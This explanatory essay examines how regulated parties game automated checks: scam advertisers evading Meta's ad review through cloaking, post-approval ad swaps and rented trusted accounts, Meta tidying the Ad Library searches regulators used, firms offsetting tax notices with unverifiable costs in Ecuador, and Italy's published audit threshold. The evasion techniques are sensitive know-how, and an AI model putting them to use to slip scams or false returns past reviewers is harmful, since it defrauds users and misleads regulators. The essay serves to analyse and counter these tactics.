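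In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy under the Digital Markets Act, which requires Google to give publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine. The Commission said the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). A breach could lead to a fine of up to 10% of Google's global revenue. The Current reports that Google called the investigation "misguided" and "without merit" and said the policy protected users from spam.

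Google and publishers disagree about what counts as a false positive. If a newspaper rents out a coupon section, Google may consider it an attempt to manipulate rankings, while the newspaper considers it an ordinary business partnership. Better detection software wouldn't settle this disagreement. Publishers' lost income doesn't show that a penalty was wrong, because a correct penalty would also cost them money.

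On August 30, 2026, Google stopped applying these manual actions to searches in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). It may instead treat the rented section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time the section ranks independently. The penalties continue elsewhere, so the same page can rank well in Germany but badly in the United States. Some sites can also dispute the result of a reconsideration request through mediation.

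Google still objected in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that applying the Digital Markets Act too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026) reports that Google also said users in the EEA would lose its spam prevention for the affected pages.

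Rijo points out that separation could eventually have much the same effect as a penalty on a page that ranked well only because of its host. Separation should be less harmful when Google makes a mistake, because a good coupon section can still rank well on its own. But separation isn't automatic, and a section doesn't lose its host's ranking signals immediately. Google hasn't given a timetable, so a promoter who rents space on a European newspaper's site may get some benefit before the ranking falls.

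## Getting banned advertisements through automated review

A seller whose pages rank badly in search results, perhaps because of a penalty, can buy an advertisement instead. The platform must first approve the ad, and most platforms ban ads for scams, counterfeits and bogus medical products. Advertisers of these get past the review mainly by controlling what the reviewer sees and when.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented platform because Reuters obtained its internal documents from 2021 to 2025. The documents also cover a case in which Meta was itself under scrutiny, and its staff worked out how to do better on a test that Japanese regulators were running.

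### How a platform reviews an ad

When an advertiser submits an ad, software examines the text and images, and a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) visits the page the ad links to. People may check unclear cases. The platform can review the ad again once it is running, usually because users reported it or software flagged it.

Platforms also assess the advertiser. Before Meta auctions advertising space, its software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, according to Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025).

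Some scams pass review because the rules don't cover them. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, which included ads for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Software that applied those policies perfectly would still have passed most of these scams.

### Cloaking

An advertiser who uses cloaking might show the platform's crawler an article about healthy eating while showing customers a page selling fake diet pills at the same address. Better language analysis would not catch this, because the checker receives only the harmless page.

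*Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) studied ten cloaking programs sold on underground forums for $167 to $13,188. The programs recognised crawlers by signs such as their network addresses and the names they send with page requests. One service charged $350 a year for a list of 54,166 crawler addresses, which it updated twice a day. Another list covered more than 50 million addresses, including those of security companies and universities.

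To detect cloaking, the researchers visited each page with 11 combinations of browser and network. With some they posed as Google's crawler, and with others they imitated a person using a phone or a home computer. They fetched the page three times with each combination, which showed how much the page varied on its own, as a news site does. They then used a classifier to determine whether the differences between combinations were large enough to suggest cloaking.

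The researchers tested the system on 94,946 labelled pages, 19,867 from counterfeit shops known for cloaking and the rest from popular websites. It caught 82.0% of the cloaked pages and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the others. The real error rates were probably lower, because some of the counterfeit shops turned out not to cloak and some of the popular sites carried ads that cloaked.

Invernizzi and colleagues then ran the system on 20,506 Google ads related to weight loss and popular mobile apps, and it flagged 4.9% as cloaked. If the error rates were the same as in the test, the misses and false positives would roughly cancel out, and the true share would also be about 4.9%. But about one in six of the flagged ads would not be cloaked, which is too many for a platform to ban every flagged ad automatically.

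The error rates may well have been different for ads, since the classifier was trained on counterfeit shops in search results. About 61% of the cloaked ads changed the content of the page without redirecting the visitor, compared with 22% of the cloaked search results. The study didn't track whether Google later removed the ads.

The researchers expected cloaking programs to adapt, for example by recognising visitors' mobile networks. They suggested having customers' own browsers compare the page they receive with a summary of what the crawler received. An advertiser has to show customers the fake diet pills to sell them. But pages that change often would set off false alarms, and some versions of the scheme would require people to report what they see online.

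### Changing an ad after approval

An advertiser can also wait for approval and then change the ad or the page it links to. This works if the platform doesn't repeat its checks. The advertiser has to know when the review is over but, unlike with cloaking, doesn't have to recognise the crawler.

Just before Canada's election in April 2025, the Social Media Lab, a Canadian research group, reported in *The Hidden Game* that scammers submitted harmless ads, such as ones for running shoes, then replaced them with fake endorsements from politicians that led to cryptocurrency scams. They sometimes changed the ads back after a short run, so a moderator responding to a complaint would find only the harmless ad.

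The group's main example is an ad with six versions, four showing shoes and two showing well-known politicians. Meta's public record listed it as active from March 14, but it had run for only 22 hours in total, at scattered times. The group doesn't say when each picture appeared. The advertiser might have submitted all six together, since other scammers are known to bundle one bad link with several good ones.

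The study doesn't estimate how common the tactic is, which would be hard to do. When Meta removed a scam ad, it often deleted the whole Facebook page behind it, and its public archive kept only political and issue ads, so the researchers' only lasting evidence was their own screenshots. Scam ads of all kinds reached many people during the campaign. The Logic reported an analysis by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, which found that nearly a quarter of Canadians had seen the fake ads on Facebook.

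A platform can counter the tactic by reviewing every change as a new ad and keeping old versions for moderators to see. Changes to the linked page are harder to catch because the page is on the advertiser's own server. The platform has to keep revisiting it, and the advertiser can combine late changes with cloaking.

### New accounts and rented accounts

If a platform removes an ad, the advertiser can submit a slightly different version from another account. Norton's *Meta scam ads* describes near-identical ads reappearing from new accounts faster than Meta took them down. Some of the ads used look-alike letters, like those in Russian procurement notices, to get past keyword filters.

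Norton, which sells security software, analysed 14.57 million ads that ran on Meta's platforms in the European Union and the United Kingdom over 23 days. It found that 30.99% led to scams, phishing or malware, but those ads received only about 304 million of 10.76 billion views, or 2.8%. The average scam ad had about 67 views, compared with about 1,000 for other ads. This would happen if scammers submitted huge numbers of disposable copies and lost most of them quickly, though small advertising budgets could also explain it.

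Ten advertisers were responsible for about 56% of the scam ads, so a platform would achieve far more by keeping those ten from returning than by removing their ads individually.

Advertisers can also rent accounts that the platform trusts. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies, whose ads had special protection. If software flagged one of these ads, it kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Reuters reported this in December 2025, in an article collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

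Horwitz tested the system by placing ads through smaller agencies that rented out these protected accounts. The ads promised a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. They ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 users, even though Horwitz had told the agencies that the ads broke Meta's rules. Meta later took down its public directory of partner agencies and said it was reviewing the programme.

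### The threshold as a business decision

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated the probability of fraud at 95% or higher, according to the documents obtained by Reuters. If the software's estimates were accurate, nine out of ten advertisers with a score of 90% would be fraudsters, and all ten would keep their accounts. An advertiser therefore only had to keep its score below 95% to stay on the platform.

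The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a platform can only ban an advertiser or do nothing. It should ban if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

where *p* is the probability of fraud, *M* is the cost of leaving a fraudster on the platform and *F* is the cost of banning an honest advertiser. A threshold of 95% makes sense if *F* is 19 times *M*. This is hard to justify if *M* includes everything that victims lose, but much easier if it includes only what the platform loses, since the platform also earns money from the fraudster's ads.

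In 2024, Meta introduced a third option, which was to make advertisers that it suspected of scams but didn't ban pay more to win an auction. These "penalty bids" were supposed to make scams less profitable and reduce the number of scam ads people saw. Meta would sell fewer such ads but earn more from each. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said tests showed that scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly. If so, Meta didn't profit from the surcharge overall, though it presumably lost less revenue than if it had banned the same advertisers.

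In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give a new one. He also said the leaked documents presented "a selective view", which is a reasonable caution about any leak.

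Other documents give more direct evidence that money influenced enforcement. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. The limit covered revenue lost from correctly blocking scams as well as from blocking honest ads by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

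Meta's experience in China suggests that poor detection was not its main problem. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

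In May 2025, Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million worth of prohibited ads in a month, mostly under the protection given to partner agencies. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". In Lazarus's *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (2025), Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity work, suggested that a platform could measure each agency's violation rate and drop the worst agencies.

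### Cleaning up the regulator's search results

Meta's Ad Library is a database of ads that anyone can search by keyword. In 2024, Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library to judge how well Meta was handling scams.

Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads. They repeatedly ran these searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent, according to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a republished Reuters report. Internal documents described the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Eventually the staff went four days without finding a scam ad. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement,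 and Japan did not impose the requirement.

Stone said this was not misleading because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Stone argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. The deletions did protect people from those particular ads, unlike the European banks' edits to payment messages, which hid the customers and let the payments continue.

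But the searches stopped being a fair sample once Meta used them to decide what to delete. Suppose there are 100,000 scam ads and the regulators' searches find 2,000. If Meta deletes 1,900 of those, the number that regulators find falls by 95%, while the total falls by 1.9%. In general, if the searches cover a share *s* of all scam ads and Meta deletes a share *d* of the ads they find, the measured number falls by *d* and the true number by only *s* × *d*. The true fall would be larger if Meta also used the deleted ads to find others from the same advertisers.

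Meta then compiled lists of keywords for other countries to "mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that a search triggered a new check of every ad in the results. These checks remove real scams, but they again concentrate enforcement on the ads that someone is looking at.

Regulators could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of all ads, or by using search terms that Meta can't predict. Meta would find it much harder to clean up the millions of European ads in Norton's survey than the results of a few dozen searches. Meta doesn't release the same data for the United States.

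Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half, which supports Meta's claim that the problem was shrinking. However, the number of reports also depends on how easy reporting is and whether users think it is worthwhile. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, which would discourage users from reporting again.

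### What identity checks achieved

An advertiser needed only an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth to open an account on Meta's platforms. An identity check makes it harder for a banned advertiser to return, because they need another person's documents each time. Like email sender authentication, this check establishes who is responsible for a message but not whether the message is honest.

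Taiwan provides the best evidence. It made platforms verify all advertisers and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Meta's own tests found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in Taiwan and Singapore, which has a similar requirement.

Taiwan's government reports much larger reductions, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for ads that impersonate people. These figures cover particular kinds of scam over a longer period. Taiwan had also set up an AI system to scan ads and a website where citizens could report them, so the reductions can't all be attributed to verification.

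Some of the fraud moved to other countries. Many scammers advertise in several countries. When Taiwan's rule blocked an ad there, Meta's software showed it more often elsewhere. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way, and according to one internal document, the harm moved too. A regulator that counts only the ads in its own country will overestimate how much fraud a local rule prevents.

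According to the documents, Meta could have introduced verification in any country within six weeks. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion and reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. That would be up to $7.9 billion a year, based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures.

Scammers can evade identity checks by renting a verified account or using AI to forge documents. A company can also pass as genuine without a real office. Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, gave a headquarters address that Reuters found did not exist. Meta had found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules on deception, and at first responded by charging it more for ads.

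Meta now aims to get 90% of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70%, according to Norton. Revenue is an odd measure of progress against fraud because so much of it comes from large, honest companies. Meta once attributed about 10% of its revenue to scams and banned goods, so it could in principle reach the target without verifying any of the advertisers responsible. Meta says it is concentrating on the riskiest categories, which would make that less likely.

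### Lawsuits and regulation in 2026

In May 2026, Santa Clara County in California sued Meta, alleging that it knowingly profited from scam ads. Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the county also counts Meta's public assurances about fighting fraud as part of the misconduct. Rhode Island filed a similar suit in October, according to Horwitz and Paul's *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (2026). Meta denies that it deliberately accepts scam ads for the revenue.

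Investors who lost money to scams have had less success. A federal judge in California dismissed two proposed class actions over nearly $30 million in losses, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. The judge held that federal securities law barred the investors' state-law claims, and did not decide whether Meta did enough to stop the ads.

The most serious regulatory action came on December 3, 2026, when the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to their users. The Commission said that millions of scam ads had appeared billions of times in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It criticised Meta's efforts to detect fake accounts and its tools for reporting scams, and suggested that Meta verify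 advertisers.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). That number doesn't measure the share of scam ads Meta caught, and it grows whenever a scammer resubmits a removed ad.

Meta can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. In 2024, Meta's staff expected penalties of no more than $1 billion for scam ads, while the ads most likely to be fraudulent brought in about $7 billion a year.

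## Tax returns: unchecked lines and published audit rules

A tax authority can compare a return with outside records, whereas a platform knows little about an advertiser beyond what the advertiser tells it. But those records usually cover only some lines of the return. A business that has to correct one of those lines may offset the correction by changing a line the authority can't check.

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) measured how much this happened in Ecuador, where the tax authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported less revenue than outside records showed. The notices concerned past years, so the firms could change only what they reported, not what they had bought or sold.

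### Ecuador's notices

Firms in Ecuador file a monthly return for value added tax (VAT), and to deduct their purchases they must list how much they bought from each supplier. The tax authority can therefore estimate a firm's sales by adding up the purchases its customers report. It also uses card payments, customs data and bank records. The estimate is normally too low, because cash sales to the public generally leave no outside record.

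The authority had collected the VAT lists electronically since 2007 but made little use of them before 2011. Of the 2009 and 2010 company returns that it could compare with outside records, 24% reported too little revenue.

The tax authority sent the notices in three rounds, in 2011 and 2012, and asked each firm to file an amended return. In the notices for 2008, it said only that it had found more revenue than the firm had reported. In those for 2009 and 2010, it also gave the amount.

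Only 19% of the firms sent a notice amended their returns for 2008, 11% for 2009 and 16% for 2010. Some never saw the notice, since about 7% of the emails bounced and others probably went to people who had left the firm. Firms also had little to fear, because under Ecuadorian law the authority could prosecute a firm for failing to amend only if an official had delivered the notice by hand, which was too expensive to do thousands of times.

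Of the amending firms that knew the amount, 36% raised their revenue to match it exactly. On average, firms that raised their revenue added 93 cents for every dollar of the gap. Of those that didn't know the amount, only 6% matched it, and firms added 36 cents per dollar. These firms seem to have underestimated how much the authority knew, so keeping the amount secret evidently didn't lead them to report more.

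The comparison is imperfect because the authority chose firms for the 2008 round slightly differently. Giving the amount also had a drawback, because it showed firms how much revenue they needed to report. The outside records miss most cash sales, so a firm that matched the figure exactly was probably still hiding some revenue.

### Where the added revenue went

In the study's sample notice, a firm had reported revenue of $190,500, while the authority had calculated $255,300, a gap of $64,800. A firm with an average response would add 93% of this gap, or about $60,300, to its reported revenue.

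The firm would also report about $57,900 more in costs, since firms added 96 cents of costs for every dollar of added revenue. Its reported profit would therefore rise by only $2,400. Companies in Ecuador had to pay 15% of their pre-tax profit to employees and 25% tax on the rest, so the authority would collect about $510 in extra tax. If the firm had added the whole $64,800 to its revenue and left its costs unchanged, the extra tax would have been about $13,800.

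Across all firms, the notices brought in only about $2 million. If every firm notified for 2009 and 2010 had matched the outside records and changed nothing else, the authority would have collected $193 million. Most of the shortfall came from firms that ignored the notices. The firms that amended their returns for those years would have paid about $23 million if they had not also added costs.

Carrillo and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the notices simply reminded firms of sales they had forgotten to report, along with the costs of making those sales. Of the notified firms, 28% had reported no revenue, which is hard to do by accident. More than half of the gaps were above $50,000. If firms had overlooked part of their ordinary business, the profit margin on the added part should have resembled the margin on the original return, but the two were unrelated.

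Firms also tended to report costs that were hard to check. They added administrative costs, such as legal and consulting fees, more often than production costs, and they changed the line "Other Administrative Costs" most often. The researchers conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably fake.

### Why firms had left out real costs

Some of the added costs may have been real ones that the firms had previously left out. In 26% of all returns, firms reported lower costs than the outside records showed, even though costs reduce their tax. Many of those firms owed no tax and had little reason to list every cost, but 5% of the returns from firms that did owe tax also underreported costs.

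Carrillo and colleagues explain this with a model in which the authority is more likely to audit a firm with a low profit margin. Tax officials told them that the margin was a key factor in choosing which firms to audit, and many owners and accountants said they watched it closely.

Suppose a firm has revenue of $1 million and costs of $800,000, but wants to pay tax on a profit of $50,000 instead of $200,000. It could report all its revenue and exaggerate its costs to $950,000, but its margin would then be a suspicious 5%. If it instead reports revenue of $100,000 and costs of $50,000, it owes the same tax, and its 50% margin makes it look like a small, healthy business. When there are no outside records, a firm in the model hides both revenue and costs.

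The authority then sends a notice showing revenue of $600,000. If the firm reports less than that, its risk of punishment jumps to the highest level the authority can manage. So if it amends at all, it reports exactly $600,000. It then decides how much cost to add. Each extra dollar of cost reduces its tax but also lowers its margin, which makes an audit more likely. If it raises its costs to $550,000, its reported profit stays at $50,000 and its margin falls to about 8%.

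All of those costs could be real, since the firm actually spent $800,000. But the firm still hides $150,000 of profit, as it did before the notice. An auditor who checked every receipt on the amended return might find nothing wrong with the costs, because the firm is now underreporting only the revenue that no outside record covers.

The model also explains why firms ignored the notices. Amending a return takes time and may increase the tax a firm owes. If the authority rarely punishes firms it knows have misreported, doing nothing can be the better choice.

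### How far the result travels

The low response rate probably has more to do with Ecuador than with outside records in general. A notice has much more effect if ignoring it leads to a bill. Most employees in the United States report their wages accurately because they know the tax authority will almost certainly detect and pursue any difference.

The method of contact may also matter. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that face-to-face audits generally had a strong positive effect on taxpayers' later compliance, while audits by mail sometimes reduced it. Tax authorities increasingly use mail because it is cheaper, and Ecuador's emails cost even less than mail.

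The added costs are more likely to occur elsewhere too, because even a powerful authority has no outside record of many business expenses. Carrillo and colleagues cite consistent findings from the United States and Armenia. But the 96-cent figure comes from the minority of firms that chose to amend. These may have been the firms that could most easily find costs to add, and the others might have paid more if the authority had forced them to respond. Firms would also have been more careful about inventing costs if they had expected a serious audit.

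An authority can audit the unchecked lines, but outside records are meant to spare it that expense. It can also allow deductions only for costs that are easy to verify, or tax a firm's revenue instead of its profit. A revenue tax is harder to evade this way, but it charges a firm with a thin margin as much as a very profitable firm with the same sales.

### Italy's published threshold

Ecuador's tax authority kept its method of selecting firms confidential, but from 1998 Italy told each small business how much revenue to report to avoid one kind of audit. The Italian system, called the Sector Studies, covered firms and self-employed people with revenue of up to about €5.2 million.

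Each spring, the authority released a free program called Gerico. A business entered details such as its wage bill, other costs and the size of its premises. Gerico then calculated the revenue the authority would presume the business had earned, using a formula that analysts had estimated for that type of business from past returns. A business that declared at least this much was exempt from audits under the Sector Studies, though the authority could still audit it for other reasons. Because Gerico showed the threshold before the business filed, the owner could adjust the return to meet it.

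Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, examined more than 26 million of these files from 2007 to 2016. They found that in the 2007–2010 files, about ten times as many businesses as expected declared revenue within one percentage point above the threshold.

These businesses probably hadn't adjusted their actual sales to hit the target. Gerico came out months after the tax year ended, too late to change that year's sales. The clustering also didn't grow in the years after each new version, as it should have if businesses had been learning to plan their sales around the formula.

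The clustering was greater in provinces with more evasion of other taxes and in industries that sell mainly to the public, where there are fewer outside records of sales. These comparisons between places and industries don't show that any particular business at the threshold was cheating, but they suggest that many businesses chose their declared revenue to satisfy the program.

### Why gaming and higher revenue can coexist

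Whether that is a failure depends on what the same businesses would have declared without a published threshold. In Di Gregorio and colleagues' model, hiding revenue saves tax but has a cost and risks an audit and a fine. When the audit risk falls, businesses hide more.

The table gives an example with invented figures, in thousands of euros. When every business faces the same audit risk, each hides 20. The authority then announces a lower risk for businesses that declare 100 or more and leaves the risk unchanged for the rest. At the lower risk, a business would like to hide 25. The figures fit the study's model if the cost of hiding revenue rises with the square of the amount hidden.

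| True revenue | Declared with equal audit risk | Declared with a published threshold of 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 112 | 92 | 100 | +8 |
| 116 | 96 | 100 | +4 |
| 150 | 130 | 125 | −5 |

The two businesses in the middle declare exactly 100 to get the lower audit risk. Both still evade tax, but they declare more than before. The largest business was already above the threshold, so it takes advantage of the lower audit risk to hide more. Total declared revenue rises by 7, and the authority does fewer audits.

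The result depends on how many businesses there are of each kind. If three businesses, rather than one, had true revenue of 150, the total would fall by 3. A published threshold therefore works best when many businesses are just below it and relatively few are far above it.

It also matters which side of the threshold is safer. In Spain, companies that report more than €6 million in revenue expect stricter enforcement, so companies near that size have a reason to report less. In Italy, businesses had to report more to reach the safer side. Each business's threshold also depended on its circumstances, so a small café didn't have to reach the same figure as a large one.

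### The 2011 reform

A reform let the researchers test whether the gains outweighed the losses. From 2011, the Italian government increased the rewards for businesses that met the threshold, exempting them from some other kinds of investigation and giving the authority one year less to audit them. To qualify, businesses also had to keep several accounting ratios within set limits. The government meanwhile encouraged closer scrutiny of those that fell short.

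It introduced the change in different industries in different years, so Di Gregorio and colleagues could compare industries that had joined with those that hadn't yet. As the model predicts, businesses moved toward the threshold, with some below it declaring more and some above it declaring less.

On average, the increases were larger. Declared revenue was 2.4% higher than in the comparison industries in the first year and 20.4% higher by the sixth. Reported costs also rose, by 2% in the first year and 20.7% in the last, and offset some of the added revenue, as in Ecuador. But much more of it remained as profit. Reported profits averaged 16.2% higher over the six years, adding a total of about €33,700 to the average business's taxable profit.

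These estimates assume that the industries would otherwise have followed similar paths. The analysis also includes only businesses that filed every year from 2007 to 2016, which were larger and more compliant than average. Because the reform did several things at once, some of the improvement may have come from closer scrutiny below the threshold or from the accounting ratios, rather than from the promise of fewer audits.

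The study's evidence that publishing the threshold worked better than keeping it secret is less direct. Italy published the threshold both before and after the reform, so the researchers relied on the model. In the model, when an authority first makes the audit risk slightly lower above the threshold, many businesses move up to it. Each further reduction attracts fewer. So if the reform still increased revenue when the difference in risk was already large, the first reductions must have increased it too. This inference holds only under certain conditions, including that audits are rare and that the reform did not rely too heavily on extra audits below the threshold.

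Even then, the Italian study compares a published threshold with a rule under which every business in a group expects the same chance of an audit. Many real secret rules are more selective. The US tax authority, for example, uses a confidential computer score to pick the returns that an audit is most likely to correct. The study doesn't show that publishing a threshold would raise more money than a good secret score.

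Misunderstanding may have helped the Italian system as well. *Taxpayer behaviour when audit rules are known* (Santoro and Fiorio) puts the actual chance of an audit for a business below the threshold at about 4%, but reports anecdotal evidence that tax advisers had spread the idea that an audit was automatic. A business that believed this would have tried much harder to reach the threshold than one that knew the true figure. If the effect had depended entirely on this mistake, it should have faded as businesses gained experience, but the effects of the 2011 reform grew over time.

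### Lowering the threshold

A business could also reach the threshold by lowering it. Santoro and Fiorio explain that the formula multiplied each input the business reported by a weight and added up the results, so reporting fewer inputs produced a lower presumed revenue. The authority could audit the inputs separately but rarely did so, at least until 2006.

Suppose the formula counts €1.50 of expected revenue for each euro of wages and €1.20 for each euro of materials. A workshop that reports €40,000 of wages and €50,000 of materials has a threshold of €120,000. If the workshop leaves out €10,000 of materials, its threshold falls to €108,000, so it can declare €12,000 less revenue without risking this kind of audit.

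This saves less than it seems to, because the workshop also loses a €10,000 deduction, so its taxable profit falls by only €2,000. Understating the size of a warehouse would save more if the formula counted floor space, because the business wouldn't lose a deduction by doing so.

The cluster at the threshold may therefore include businesses that raised their revenue and others that lowered their targets. The rise in reported profits after 2011 is better evidence than the clustering, because a business that only lowered its target would not have reported more profit. Outside records would make this manipulation riskier, because an authority with VAT lists like Ecuador's could see that the workshop's suppliers had sold it more materials than it reported buying.

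### When an authority should publish its rules

Tax authorities generally keep their audit rules secret. In slides on an earlier version of the Italian study, Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) attribute this to the "folk wisdom" that secrecy discourages evasion by taxpayers who are hard to monitor. A taxpayer who doesn't know what triggers an audit has to be careful about everything.

However, audit rules are hard to keep secret. Many firms in Ecuador had worked out that their profit margin mattered and reported their figures accordingly. In the United States, many tax professionals say they have recognised the main features of the confidential audit score. A partly secret rule may favour taxpayers who can afford professional advice and leave an honest small business with no idea why it keeps getting audited.

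The Italian threshold worked better than most published rules would because the easiest way to meet it was often to declare more taxable income. But when finance researchers published their list of negative words, a company could improve its score with almost no effort by replacing "declined". Publishing a rule is generally safer when meeting it requires some real compliance and the regulated party can't easily change the other information the rule depends on.

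A tax authority could announce the revenue threshold, as Italy did, but keep secret how it chooses which inputs to verify. Businesses would still know what revenue to aim for, but they would have more reason to report their inputs honestly. Neither study tested this combination.

### The Elsbury case

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), tried to keep secret whether and how the team that checks claims for research and development (R&D) tax relief used language models such as ChatGPT. This information is much less specific than an audit threshold. Tom Elsbury, who runs a business specialising in R&D tax relief, asked for it in December 2023. He suspected that officials were using language models to write letters, because some letters contained American spellings and long dashes, and made claims that didn't fit the facts of the case.

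According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, HMRC's analysis had found that almost 25% of claims under the scheme for small and medium-sized companies were wrong or fraudulent.

HMRC first said that it held the information but would not release it. In September 2024 it instead refused to confirm or deny that it held anything, arguing that details of its methods could reveal opportunities to evade them. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, accepted the refusal that November, reasoning that fraudsters would be less confident of success if they were uncertain what HMRC knew or used.

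In *Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal overturned that decision. The judges considered it "untenable" for HMRC to refuse to confirm something it had already confirmed twice. They also found that HMRC had offered no evidence that a simple confirmation would lead to more fraud, and that the Commissioner had given too little weight to the benefits of transparency.

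The tribunal thought secrecy might be doing harm. Elsbury said honest companies were abandoning claims because they distrusted HMRC's letters, and that the share of claims HMRC challenged had risen from 2–5% to around 20%. The number of claims had fallen from between 80,000 and 90,000 in earlier years to 66,000 in 2022–23. The tribunal found it plausible that discouraged honest claimants accounted for as much of the fall as deterred fraudsters did.

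*R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent as SME claims drop* (Ingham, 2026) reports that claims fell by another 17% in 2024–25, and those from small and medium-sized companies by nearly 20%, while the total amount claimed rose 5% to £8.2 billion. The drop among smaller companies could mean that honest ones were giving up, or that HMRC was stopping fraud in the scheme where it was most common. The government had also reformed that scheme, so these figures don't show which explanation is right.

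The ruling is a limited test of HMRC's argument. The regulator didn't attend the hearing, so nobody challenged Elsbury's evidence. The tribunal also put some of its reasoning about fraud in a confidential annex. It ordered HMRC only to say whether it held the information, and then either release it or give its legal grounds for refusing.

### What HMRC disclosed

HMRC replied that its R&D compliance team did not use generative AI, which was "not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters". Scottish Financial News' *HMRC accused of 'cover-up' over staff's unauthorised use of AI* reports this reply. It also reports that unnamed sources told the Financial Times that individual caseworkers had used AI on R&D claims in 2023, and that HMRC had later disciplined a number of people for using it in correspondence.

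Both accounts could be true, because a statement about approved use doesn't cover staff who broke the rules. Elsbury called the reply "smoke and mirrors". HMRC repeated that it had not used the technology for R&D claims and said that a human opens, manages and decides every enquiry. The accountancy firm Azets, in *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used in assessing R&D*, says the reply showed that HMRC's plans for AI included the R&D team but gave no details about limiting informal use by caseworkers.

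HMRC's reply probably wouldn't help anyone write a better fraudulent claim. A fraudster would learn from it only that the team had no approved language model, and at most would stop fearing a tool that didn't exist. A spammer who tests messages on a filter learns which words to change. HMRC would have had a much stronger case for withholding a list of the phrases or figures that trigger an enquiry.

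HMRC has since become more open about AI in general. In April 2026, its head of AI, James Mitton, said it wanted to be "the most AI-enabled tax authority on the planet" (Horton, 2026, *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*). HMRC can still keep its audit rules secret, because announcing the number of licences for an office assistant doesn't reveal how it selects claims to investigate.

*HMRC to gain powers to inspect software behind tax calculations* (Ingham, 2026) reports that UK reforms expected to apply in 2027 could let HMRC inspect the software and automated processes behind the figures on a tax return. The draft reforms could cover tax calculations made with AI and related records, but they don't explicitly give HMRC access to full chatbot conversations, according to IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat* (2026). If the software kept earlier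 drafts of the return, HMRC might be able to see whether a business had tried several sets of inputs before choosing the one that produced the lowest tax.

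## A model of when rewording pays

A business can run its tax software many times with different inputs because each run costs almost nothing. If each run were expensive, the business would have to decide whether another was worth it. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this choice, and their models help explain when a regulated party will reword a text rather than comply.

### The cost of another try

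Suppose that getting a listing past a check is worth *V* = 100 to a seller. Each reworded version costs *c* to write and submit, and has the same chance of passing, *p* = 0.1, whatever happened to the others. If the seller keeps trying until one passes, this takes 1/*p* = 10 tries on average. Rewording therefore pays if

*c* / *p* < *V*

If each version costs 20, the expected cost is 200 and the seller loses 100 on average. If each version costs 0.1, the expected cost is 1 and the seller gains 99 on average.

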